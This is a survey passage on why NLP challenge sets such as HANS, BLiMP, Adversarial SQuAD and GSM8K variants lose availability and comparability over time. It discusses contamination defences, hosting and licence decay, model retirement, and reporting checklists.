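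Test sets with marker strings stay reusable and their results stay comparable, because every team still runs the same public items. But the strings work only if developers filter for them and every copy includes them. A question quoted in a paper or forum post usually lacks the string. Developers who search for the test questions themselves can similarly miss reworded versions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes training on paraphrased GSM8K questions, with the same numbers and answers, as a harder form of contamination, because the model never sees an exact copy.

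*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on how well benchmarks measure what they should, recommends adding a marker string and a set of withheld questions to GSM8K. The withheld questions would still be useful, but the thousands of copies already online would lack the string.

Encryption gives stronger protection against accidental contamination. The team publishes the test as an encrypted file along with the key, so other teams can unlock it and run exactly the same items, while programs that collect web text get only unreadable characters. In 2023 Jacovi and colleagues urged dataset makers to stop uploading test data in plain text. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists encryption and restrictive licences among the remedies for contamination. But the protection ends as soon as someone posts an unlocked copy, and it can't stop a developer who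 wants to train on the test.

A third option is to split one pool of questions at random into a public part and a private part. Other teams can inspect and run the public part, and the private part shows whether they score as well on unseen questions. Using a single pool avoids most of the work GSM1k needed to match its questions to GSM8K's. Public scores remain comparable as long as the files exist, but somebody has to keep running the private part to check them.

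Even scores on a fully private test can mislead if developers can submit models many times. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers, so it has no fixed answer key to leak. Gevers and colleagues report that the team behind Llama 4 submitted 27 private variants of the model to it, which artificially raised the model's score. If a team tests many variants and publishes only the best score, some of that score is luck. A private test set therefore needs a limit on submissions or a rule that every score becomes public.

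## Why few challenge sets stay public and comparable, and what helps

All eight tests worked when their papers came out. The table compares what has happened to the tests since.

| Case | How the items are made | What is public | Host | Used by other teams | Renewed | Can it be run in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | A program writes distractors, people correct them | Items, code | CodaLab, copy on Hugging Face | Yes, with different scoring | No | Yes, but the copy relies on a loading script |
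| HANS | A program fills templates | Items, generator | GitHub, copy on Hugging Face | Yes, mostly on small models | The generator can make new items | Yes |
| Contrast sets | Experts edit test items | All ten sets | GitHub | Some of the ten | No | Yes |
| HotpotQA sets | Programs add, remove or filter text | Two of the three sets | GitHub | Rarely | No | Two of the three |
| BLiMP | A program fills templates | Items, generator, model outputs, human judgments | GitHub | Widely | New languages and vocabulary | Yes |
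| ACES | Programs and people edit older datasets | Items, scoring scripts | GitHub, Hugging Face | Yes, through WMT | Resubmitted once, in 2023 | Yes |
| ANLI and Dynabench | People try to fool a model | Three ANLI rounds | GitHub, with the platform at MLCommons | Yes | No recent round reported | ANLI yes, the platform unclear |
| GSM8K variants | Templates (GSM-Symbolic) or new questions (GSM1k) | Both, but not GSM-NoOp | GitHub, Hugging Face | GSM-Symbolic yes | GSM-Symbolic, by program | Yes, but models may have trained on them |

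Most challenge set files still exist, but comparable scores are much rarer. Adversarial SQuAD and HANS have both been online for over seven years, yet neither seems to have a published score for a leading 2026 model. The older scores come from different subsets, prompts and training runs.

These eight cases probably make challenge sets look more available than they are, because most of them are well known. A set that disappeared soon after its paper would have left little to study. Even so, two of the eight include a set that other teams can't run: Lee and colleagues' selection of HotpotQA questions, and GSM-NoOp.

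### No count of challenge sets exists

Nobody seems to have counted how many NLP challenge sets are still available. Ho and colleagues' survey of reading comprehension doesn't record whether anyone can download the files.

The nearest count covers NLP research in general rather than challenge sets in particular. In *Shoulders of Giants*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) examined papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. More than 30% of the papers they analysed promised to release data, code or models but didn't. In the most detailed part of the study, they followed every link in 430 papers from 2020 to 2023 that had promised a release. They counted a promise as broken if the paper gave no link, the link was dead or the repository didn't contain what the paper had promised.

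This method could understate or overstate how many challenge sets are missing. Ranathunga and colleagues accepted any repository that contained the right kind of files, without checking that everything was there, so some incomplete releases passed. But they also sampled similar numbers of papers for high-resource and low-resource languages, and data were missing more often for the low-resource ones. Most challenge sets are in English, a high-resource language, so fewer of them may be missing.

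*Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 450 datasets of medical and biomedical text. Anyone could download 28.2% of them, another 9.5% required registration, and 13.1% required a written request.

In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) traced the datasets used in 517 papers on programs that recommend films, products and the like. They found a link for 70.2% of the datasets, but 12.4% of those links were dead, and a few others led to closed competitions or request forms. Only 154 of the 265 datasets in this count (58%) had a working link to the original source. Of the datasets in the survey, 46.1% appeared in just one paper.

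Neither field is a good guide to how many challenge sets are public, because hospitals withhold patient records for privacy and companies withhold customer data. Makers of challenge sets rarely face these obstacles, since they mostly invent the items or edit public ones. The figures for dead links and single use are more relevant, because a challenge set's website can also go offline, or only one team may ever use the set.

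### Nobody has the job of maintaining the set

A team often makes a challenge set to support a claim about something else. Lee and colleagues filtered HotpotQA to show that their training method worked. After reporting the results, they had little reason to maintain the list of 1,653 questions. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, write that machine learning researchers have long valued work on data less than work on models.

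Links to datasets can also break when researchers change jobs. *Masader* (2021), a catalogue of Arabic language datasets, describes "orphan datasets" whose links stopped working because the researcher had left the university that hosted the page.

Mistakes in a dataset can be hard to correct once its makers are gone. Longjohn and colleagues describe a 1994 dataset of German bank customers that researchers use to test predictions of credit risk. Its documentation got the codes of eight variables wrong. For example, it listed the code for renters as the code for homeowners. A researcher named Groemping found the early papers about the data, worked out the right codes and published a corrected version in 2019. The faulty original has still been widely used.

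Longjohn and colleagues recommend that websites hosting datasets require a named contact for each one, preferably one of its makers. This takes almost no effort, but it only helps if that person has time to answer.

Gardner and colleagues recommended a more ambitious remedy, releasing a challenge set together with its base dataset. The team that maintains the dataset then maintains both. CondaQA's edits were released this way and labeled by type, so Gill and colleagues could report results for each type. They couldn't do so for the DROP contrast sets, which came out after DROP itself and lack such labels. This comparison favors the remedy, but it involves only two datasets, and better record-keeping would explain the difference just as well as the timing of the release.

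The best evidence for giving someone the job comes from WMT's yearly rounds, although they help new sets more than old ones.

### The set depends on one base dataset

A challenge set made by editing someone else's data is subject to the licence of that data. Adversarial SQuAD contains passages from Wikipedia, whose licence requires adapted text to carry the same terms. The copy on Hugging Face has an MIT licence, which has no such condition and so probably does not cover the passages.

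Even a challenge set that is not built from an existing dataset can have unclear licence terms. HANS contains only program-generated sentences, yet in January 2025 Hugging Face listed the licence of its copy as "unknown". Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of over 1,800 text datasets in which 69% had no licence specified on Hugging Face. Many researchers will use a set without a clear licence anyway, but a company may not.

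A challenge set's dependence on the shortcuts in its base dataset is harder to fix. HANS targets shortcuts that models learn from MultiNLI, and AddSent targets those they learn from SQuAD. When researchers stopped fine-tuning their best models on those datasets, they had less reason to run the tests. BLiMP tests rules of English rather than shortcuts learned from a training set, and sentences that were acceptable in 2019 are still acceptable. This probably helps explain why people still use it.

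One remedy is to replace the base dataset, as the group behind the DiRe probe did when it built MuSiQue. But a new dataset has no earlier scores to compare against. Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, point out that even re-releasing an old dataset with a new training and test split means new scores can't be compared with published ones. They suggest keeping the old test set and adding challenge sets alongside it to form an "evaluation suite".

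### GEM's 80 sets and the shared repository

Mille and colleagues did this for GEM, a collection of tests for programs that generate text, such as summaries, simplified sentences or descriptions of data. They made 80 additional test sets of three kinds:

- Subpopulations (31 sets) sort the existing test items by some property, such as the number of facts the model has to describe. They need no new text.
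- Transformations (24 sets) change the input. A program adds typing errors, removes the final punctuation mark, replaces numbers, shuffles the order of the facts, or translates the text into German and back.
- Data shifts (25 sets) use other data. Three of them contain news articles about Covid-19, for summarisation models whose training articles were all written before the pandemic.

Of the 25 data-shift sets in the total, 22 are random samples of 500 items from the training or validation data. Mille and colleagues included them to reveal models that had overfitted to that data. These samples don't isolate anything difficult, so they are not challenge sets in the sense used for HANS or BLiMP.

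To limit the computation needed to run models, each transformed set has only about 500 items. These may be easier or harder than the rest of the test, so Mille and colleagues compare each transformed set with its "parent", the unmodified versions of the same items. For example, suppose a model scores 71 on 500 items with typing errors and 74 on the same items without them. The errors lowered its score by 3 points, but they would seem to have helped if the 71 were compared with the model's score of 70 on the full test of 5,000 items.

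Failure is also harder to define in text generation. A reading comprehension question still has one right answer after a distractor is added, but a summary can be right in many ways, so a changed summary may be as good as the original. Mille and colleagues therefore describe the outputs in several ways instead of relying on one score. They tested four models and found that small edits lowered the models' performance, though people would easily cope with them, and that ordinary test sets overstated how well models handle new topics. These results are now historical, since the models date from 2021 or earlier.

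Some of the automatic edits may have changed the meaning. After translating a text into German and back, the program rejected the result only if its length had changed by more than 35%. This check catches missing sentences but not wrong words.

The tools for making the sets are in NL-Augmenter, a shared repository under the MIT licence. Anyone can contribute a new transformation or a new way of selecting items. Reusing these tools can reduce the work of making a set, because a program that adds typing errors to news articles can also add them to dialogue. The large number of sets produced in this one project is good evidence for that.

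A shared program for building challenge sets is not evidence that other teams will use the same sets. It can make scores less comparable if each team runs it on different items but reports the result under the program's name. This happened with the version of AddSentDiverse in the TextFlint toolkit. GEM reduced the risk by publishing the finished files as well as the program. No study seems to have counted how many later papers used those files.

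GenBench addresses the related problem of finding earlier work that tested the same thing under another name. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of how well models perform on data unlike their training data and provides a taxonomy for classifying them. With shared categories, a team planning a test of word order could find existing tests before making a new one. But a taxonomy can't keep files online or make two scores comparable, and there is no clear evidence that this one has led teams to reuse more sets.

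### The same name can refer to different tests

Researchers who download the same files can still run different tests, as the different ways of scoring AddSent show.

Researchers can easily inoculate a model against HANS by accident. Hugging Face's copy has two files, "train" and "validation". The validation file is the actual test, and the training file contains extra items that McCoy and colleagues generated from the same templates. If a researcher follows the usual routine of training on one file and testing on the other, the model will learn the test's templates and get a nearly perfect score.

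Mismatched labels can also cause scoring errors. The script uses 0 for entailment and 1 for non-entailment, but an NLI model might use 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. If the researcher compares the numbers directly, every answer of "contradiction" counts as wrong when it should count as non-entailment, and the model appears to rely on word overlap more than it does.

HANS scores also change with the training seed or, for models used without fine-tuning, with the prompt. Gevers and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which small changes to the format of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, moved models up or down a ranking by as many as eight places. They also cite a survey of 212 papers on language models, which found that only 20.7% sufficiently controlled for differences in prompts and settings.

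### Fixed versions and scoring scripts

Version numbers prevent confusion about which copy of a dataset was used. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, had been a standard test for classification programs for years before researchers discovered that several versions were in circulation. Longjohn and colleagues cite a flower whose petal length is 4 in one version and 5 in another. Published scores on Iris may therefore not be comparable, and readers can't tell from most papers which version was used. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that hosting sites assign a new version number whenever a file changes and record what changed and why.

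Correcting a challenge set can also make its scores hard to compare. In one Quebec French file, the acceptable and unacceptable sentences were swapped. Once someone fixes it, readers won't be able to tell scores from before and after the fix apart unless the two files have different version numbers.

A scoring script lets researchers compare results by specifying what the data file doesn't, such as how to merge labels or handle several versions of an item. But providing a script doesn't make comparison likely. ACES and both of Trivedi and colleagues' HotpotQA tests came with scripts, but hardly anyone else used the HotpotQA ones.

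### When the old model is gone

A newer obstacle to comparison is that commercial models become unavailable when their owners turn them off. Even with a fixed file and a script, a team may want to rerun an old model, for instance because a better prompt has become standard. This is easy with BERT, which anyone can download.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how often this affects NLP research. They used a language model to extract model names from 74,029 ACL Anthology papers published between 2018 and June 2026, then matched the commercial models with the retirement dates on their providers' websites. The extraction was about 95% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers. Nearly half of the papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

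| Papers using a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one model deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one model shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such model shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

A deprecated model is one its provider has scheduled for retirement, so some models in the second row still ran in June 2026. The real numbers are probably higher, because many papers give only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which Dong and colleagues couldn't match to a date. Only 14% of the mentions included an exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o".

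These papers used closed models for many purposes, and only some ran challenge sets, but the same limits apply to challenge-set scores. If OpenAI shuts down the version of GPT-4 that Yuan and colleagues tested on HANS, their figures will be the only record of how that version performed.

Open models avoid this problem, and slightly more than half of the papers since 2023 used at least one. Most of these models are small, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44% of the mentions where Dong and colleagues could determine the model's size. A researcher who wants scores that others can check in ten years will therefore often have to test a model weaker than the best available.

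### Keeping the answers to every item

Publishing a model's answer to every item solves part of this problem, because later researchers can rescore the answers without running the model again. Suppose a model got 90% on a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone later finds that 30 of the gold labels are wrong. If only the 90% was published, the corrected score could be anywhere from 87% to 93%, but anyone who has the model's answers can compute it exactly.

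The answers also allow analyses that the first team left out, such as splitting HANS accuracy by label or calculating consistency on contrast sets.

Releasing human judgments and trained models is among the remedies with the clearest evidence. Tang and Qu's study of label checking used human judgments that BLiMP's creators had released years earlier. Other researchers reused the 100 fine-tuned models that McCoy, Min and Linzen released. Both later studies would have cost far more without these releases.

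Item-level results can't show how an old model would have responded to a new prompt. Posting them also puts more copies of the test items and their correct answers online, where they may end up in training data. A team could post only the item numbers and the model's answers, which is enough for anyone who already has the set.

### Inclusion in common evaluation software

Researchers are more likely to run a test that is already in the software they use. BLiMP, the clearest example, is part of both *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and the BabyLM challenge. All BabyLM participants run the same items in the same way, so each round adds a new set of comparable BLiMP scores.

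It is hard to say how much BabyLM contributed to BLiMP's success. Its popularity probably also helped it get chosen, since organisers prefer tests that are already popular and easy to run. But BLiMP's main period of reuse includes several years of BabyLM, whereas the HotpotQA sets had no comparable event and attracted few users, even though some were also public and documented.

A drawback of shared software is that its designers make choices for everyone who uses it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* adjusts for sentence length, so its BLiMP scores are comparable with each other but not necessarily with those from Warstadt and colleagues. A paper that reports a BLiMP score should therefore name the dataset, the software and the software version.

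### Hosting decays

Many researchers download test sets with a program from Hugging Face called *datasets*, which can load a set with a single line of code. For years, the page for a set could hold a loading script instead of the data. The script was a short program that ran on the user's computer, fetched the files from another site and arranged them in columns. In 2025, version 4.0.0 of *datasets* dropped support for these scripts.

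In January 2025, Hugging Face's copy of HANS depended on such a script, which fetched two text files from its makers' GitHub page. The copy of Adversarial SQuAD has one too. Current versions of the program can't use either script, so each copy will work only if someone has converted it to ordinary data files.

The data were unaffected. The makers' GitHub repository has the HANS test as a plain text file that any program can read, in a format similar to MultiNLI's. Researchers can also install an older version of *datasets*, but this may conflict with software that needs a newer one.

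The same change broke GAIA, a set of questions for testing AI assistants. NelsonGc reported the problem on GAIA's page, in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, and asked for a version without a script. A maintainer replied that they hadn't had time to fix it and would welcome help. Another user then converted the set to Parquet, a standard format for tables, and offered the result. A set that only two teams have run may wait much longer for a fix, because it has fewer users who could do the work.

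### Losing the record of scores

The website Papers with Code linked papers to their code and datasets and kept tables of the best scores on each test, so a researcher could see who had run a challenge set and how well their models had done. Facebook, now Meta, had bought the site. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, Meta closed it around 24 July 2025, and the live tables and the interface for retrieving data from them disappeared. CodeSOTA offers a competing service, but it also directs readers to an archive of the old records.

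In June 2026, Niels (2026), a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, presented a new version of the site. AI agents extract scores from papers, and Niels checks the results. A former manager of the original site said in the discussion that Meta had let it "rot".

At that point the new site covered only high-impact papers with leading results. That is a sensible start, but it leaves out most of what users of challenge sets need. A paper that tests a small model on HANS to study shortcuts doesn't have a leading result, so its scores could remain available only in its PDF for a long time.

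CodaLab closed its competition service with less damage. The service stopped accepting new competitions in September 2025 and stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026, about a year after the first announcement (Letournel, 2026, *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*). Users can still download the existing datasets, and organisers can move a competition to the successor, Codabench, which accepts the old format. But a competition with a secret test set can't score new models unless its organiser moves it. The announcement doesn't apply to CodaLab Worksheets, a separate part of CodaLab that holds the Adversarial SQuAD files.

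### Plain files in a permanent archive

All of these failures happened in something built around the data, such as a script, a table of scores or a submission system. The simplest protection is therefore to store the data as a plain text or table file, which needs no particular software, in an archive committed to keeping it.

Researchers disagree on whether GitHub is good enough for hosting datasets. *Masader* recommends it as a solution to dead university web pages. Longjohn and colleagues list it with personal websites as a place where datasets often lack a persistent identifier, a permanent code such as a DOI that leads to the data even if their address changes. A project stays on GitHub when its owner changes universities, but the owner can delete or rename it at any time, and nothing marks one version of the files as official.

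An archive such as Zenodo assigns a DOI to each version of a dataset, but few researchers use one. Of the 272 places where Ranathunga and colleagues looked for promised data, 188 were on GitHub, 10 on Zenodo and 6 on Hugging Face. Another 58 were on sites outside their list of common repositories.

No study seems to have compared how long challenge sets stay available in an archive and on GitHub. Ranathunga and colleagues found that most tools were on personal or institutional websites and that some of these were no longer maintained, while most links to code, nearly all of it on GitHub, still worked. This supports moving away from personal pages, but provides little evidence on whether files last longer in an archive than on GitHub. The main argument for using an archive is that it takes little effort, since a team can keep its GitHub page and deposit a copy of the files in an afternoon.

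An archive also preserves mistakes. Zenodo stores what people upload without reviewing it, so a challenge set with swapped labels will stay there, with its DOI, until its makers add a corrected version.

### Checklists

In 2025, Gevers and colleagues proposed two checklists to combine these practices, one for people who create benchmarks and one for people who use them. They did so because they found that most proposed solutions address only a few problems each. For example, adding new items to a test helps against memorization but can fill the test with items that one particular model gets wrong.

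The lists were tried out on three existing benchmarks, SuperGLUE, WinoGrande and ARC-AGI, which shows that their questions can be answered for real tests. The trial didn't test whether sets made with the lists last longer or get more use, which would require comparing them with sets made without the lists.

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting models. Authors would give each model's exact version, how they accessed it, whether its provider has scheduled its retirement, how others could repeat the experiment afterwards, and what it cost. Maintainers of a challenge set could ask on its page for the same details with every score. The proposal dates from November 2026, so nobody has had time to test it.

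Earlier checklists have had mixed results. Several leading conferences already require authors to complete one on reproducibility, yet 86% of the mentions of closed models in Dong and colleagues' data lack an exact version. This isn't a fair test of checklists in general, since the existing ones don't yet cover the retirement of models. But authors can also easily answer "yes" on a form. Ranathunga and colleagues found that at LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, 36% of the papers that promised to release data gave no link to a repository. Reviewers would catch such cases if they had to open the link and run the scoring script, and conferences would catch them if they accepted dataset papers only after the files were in an archive.
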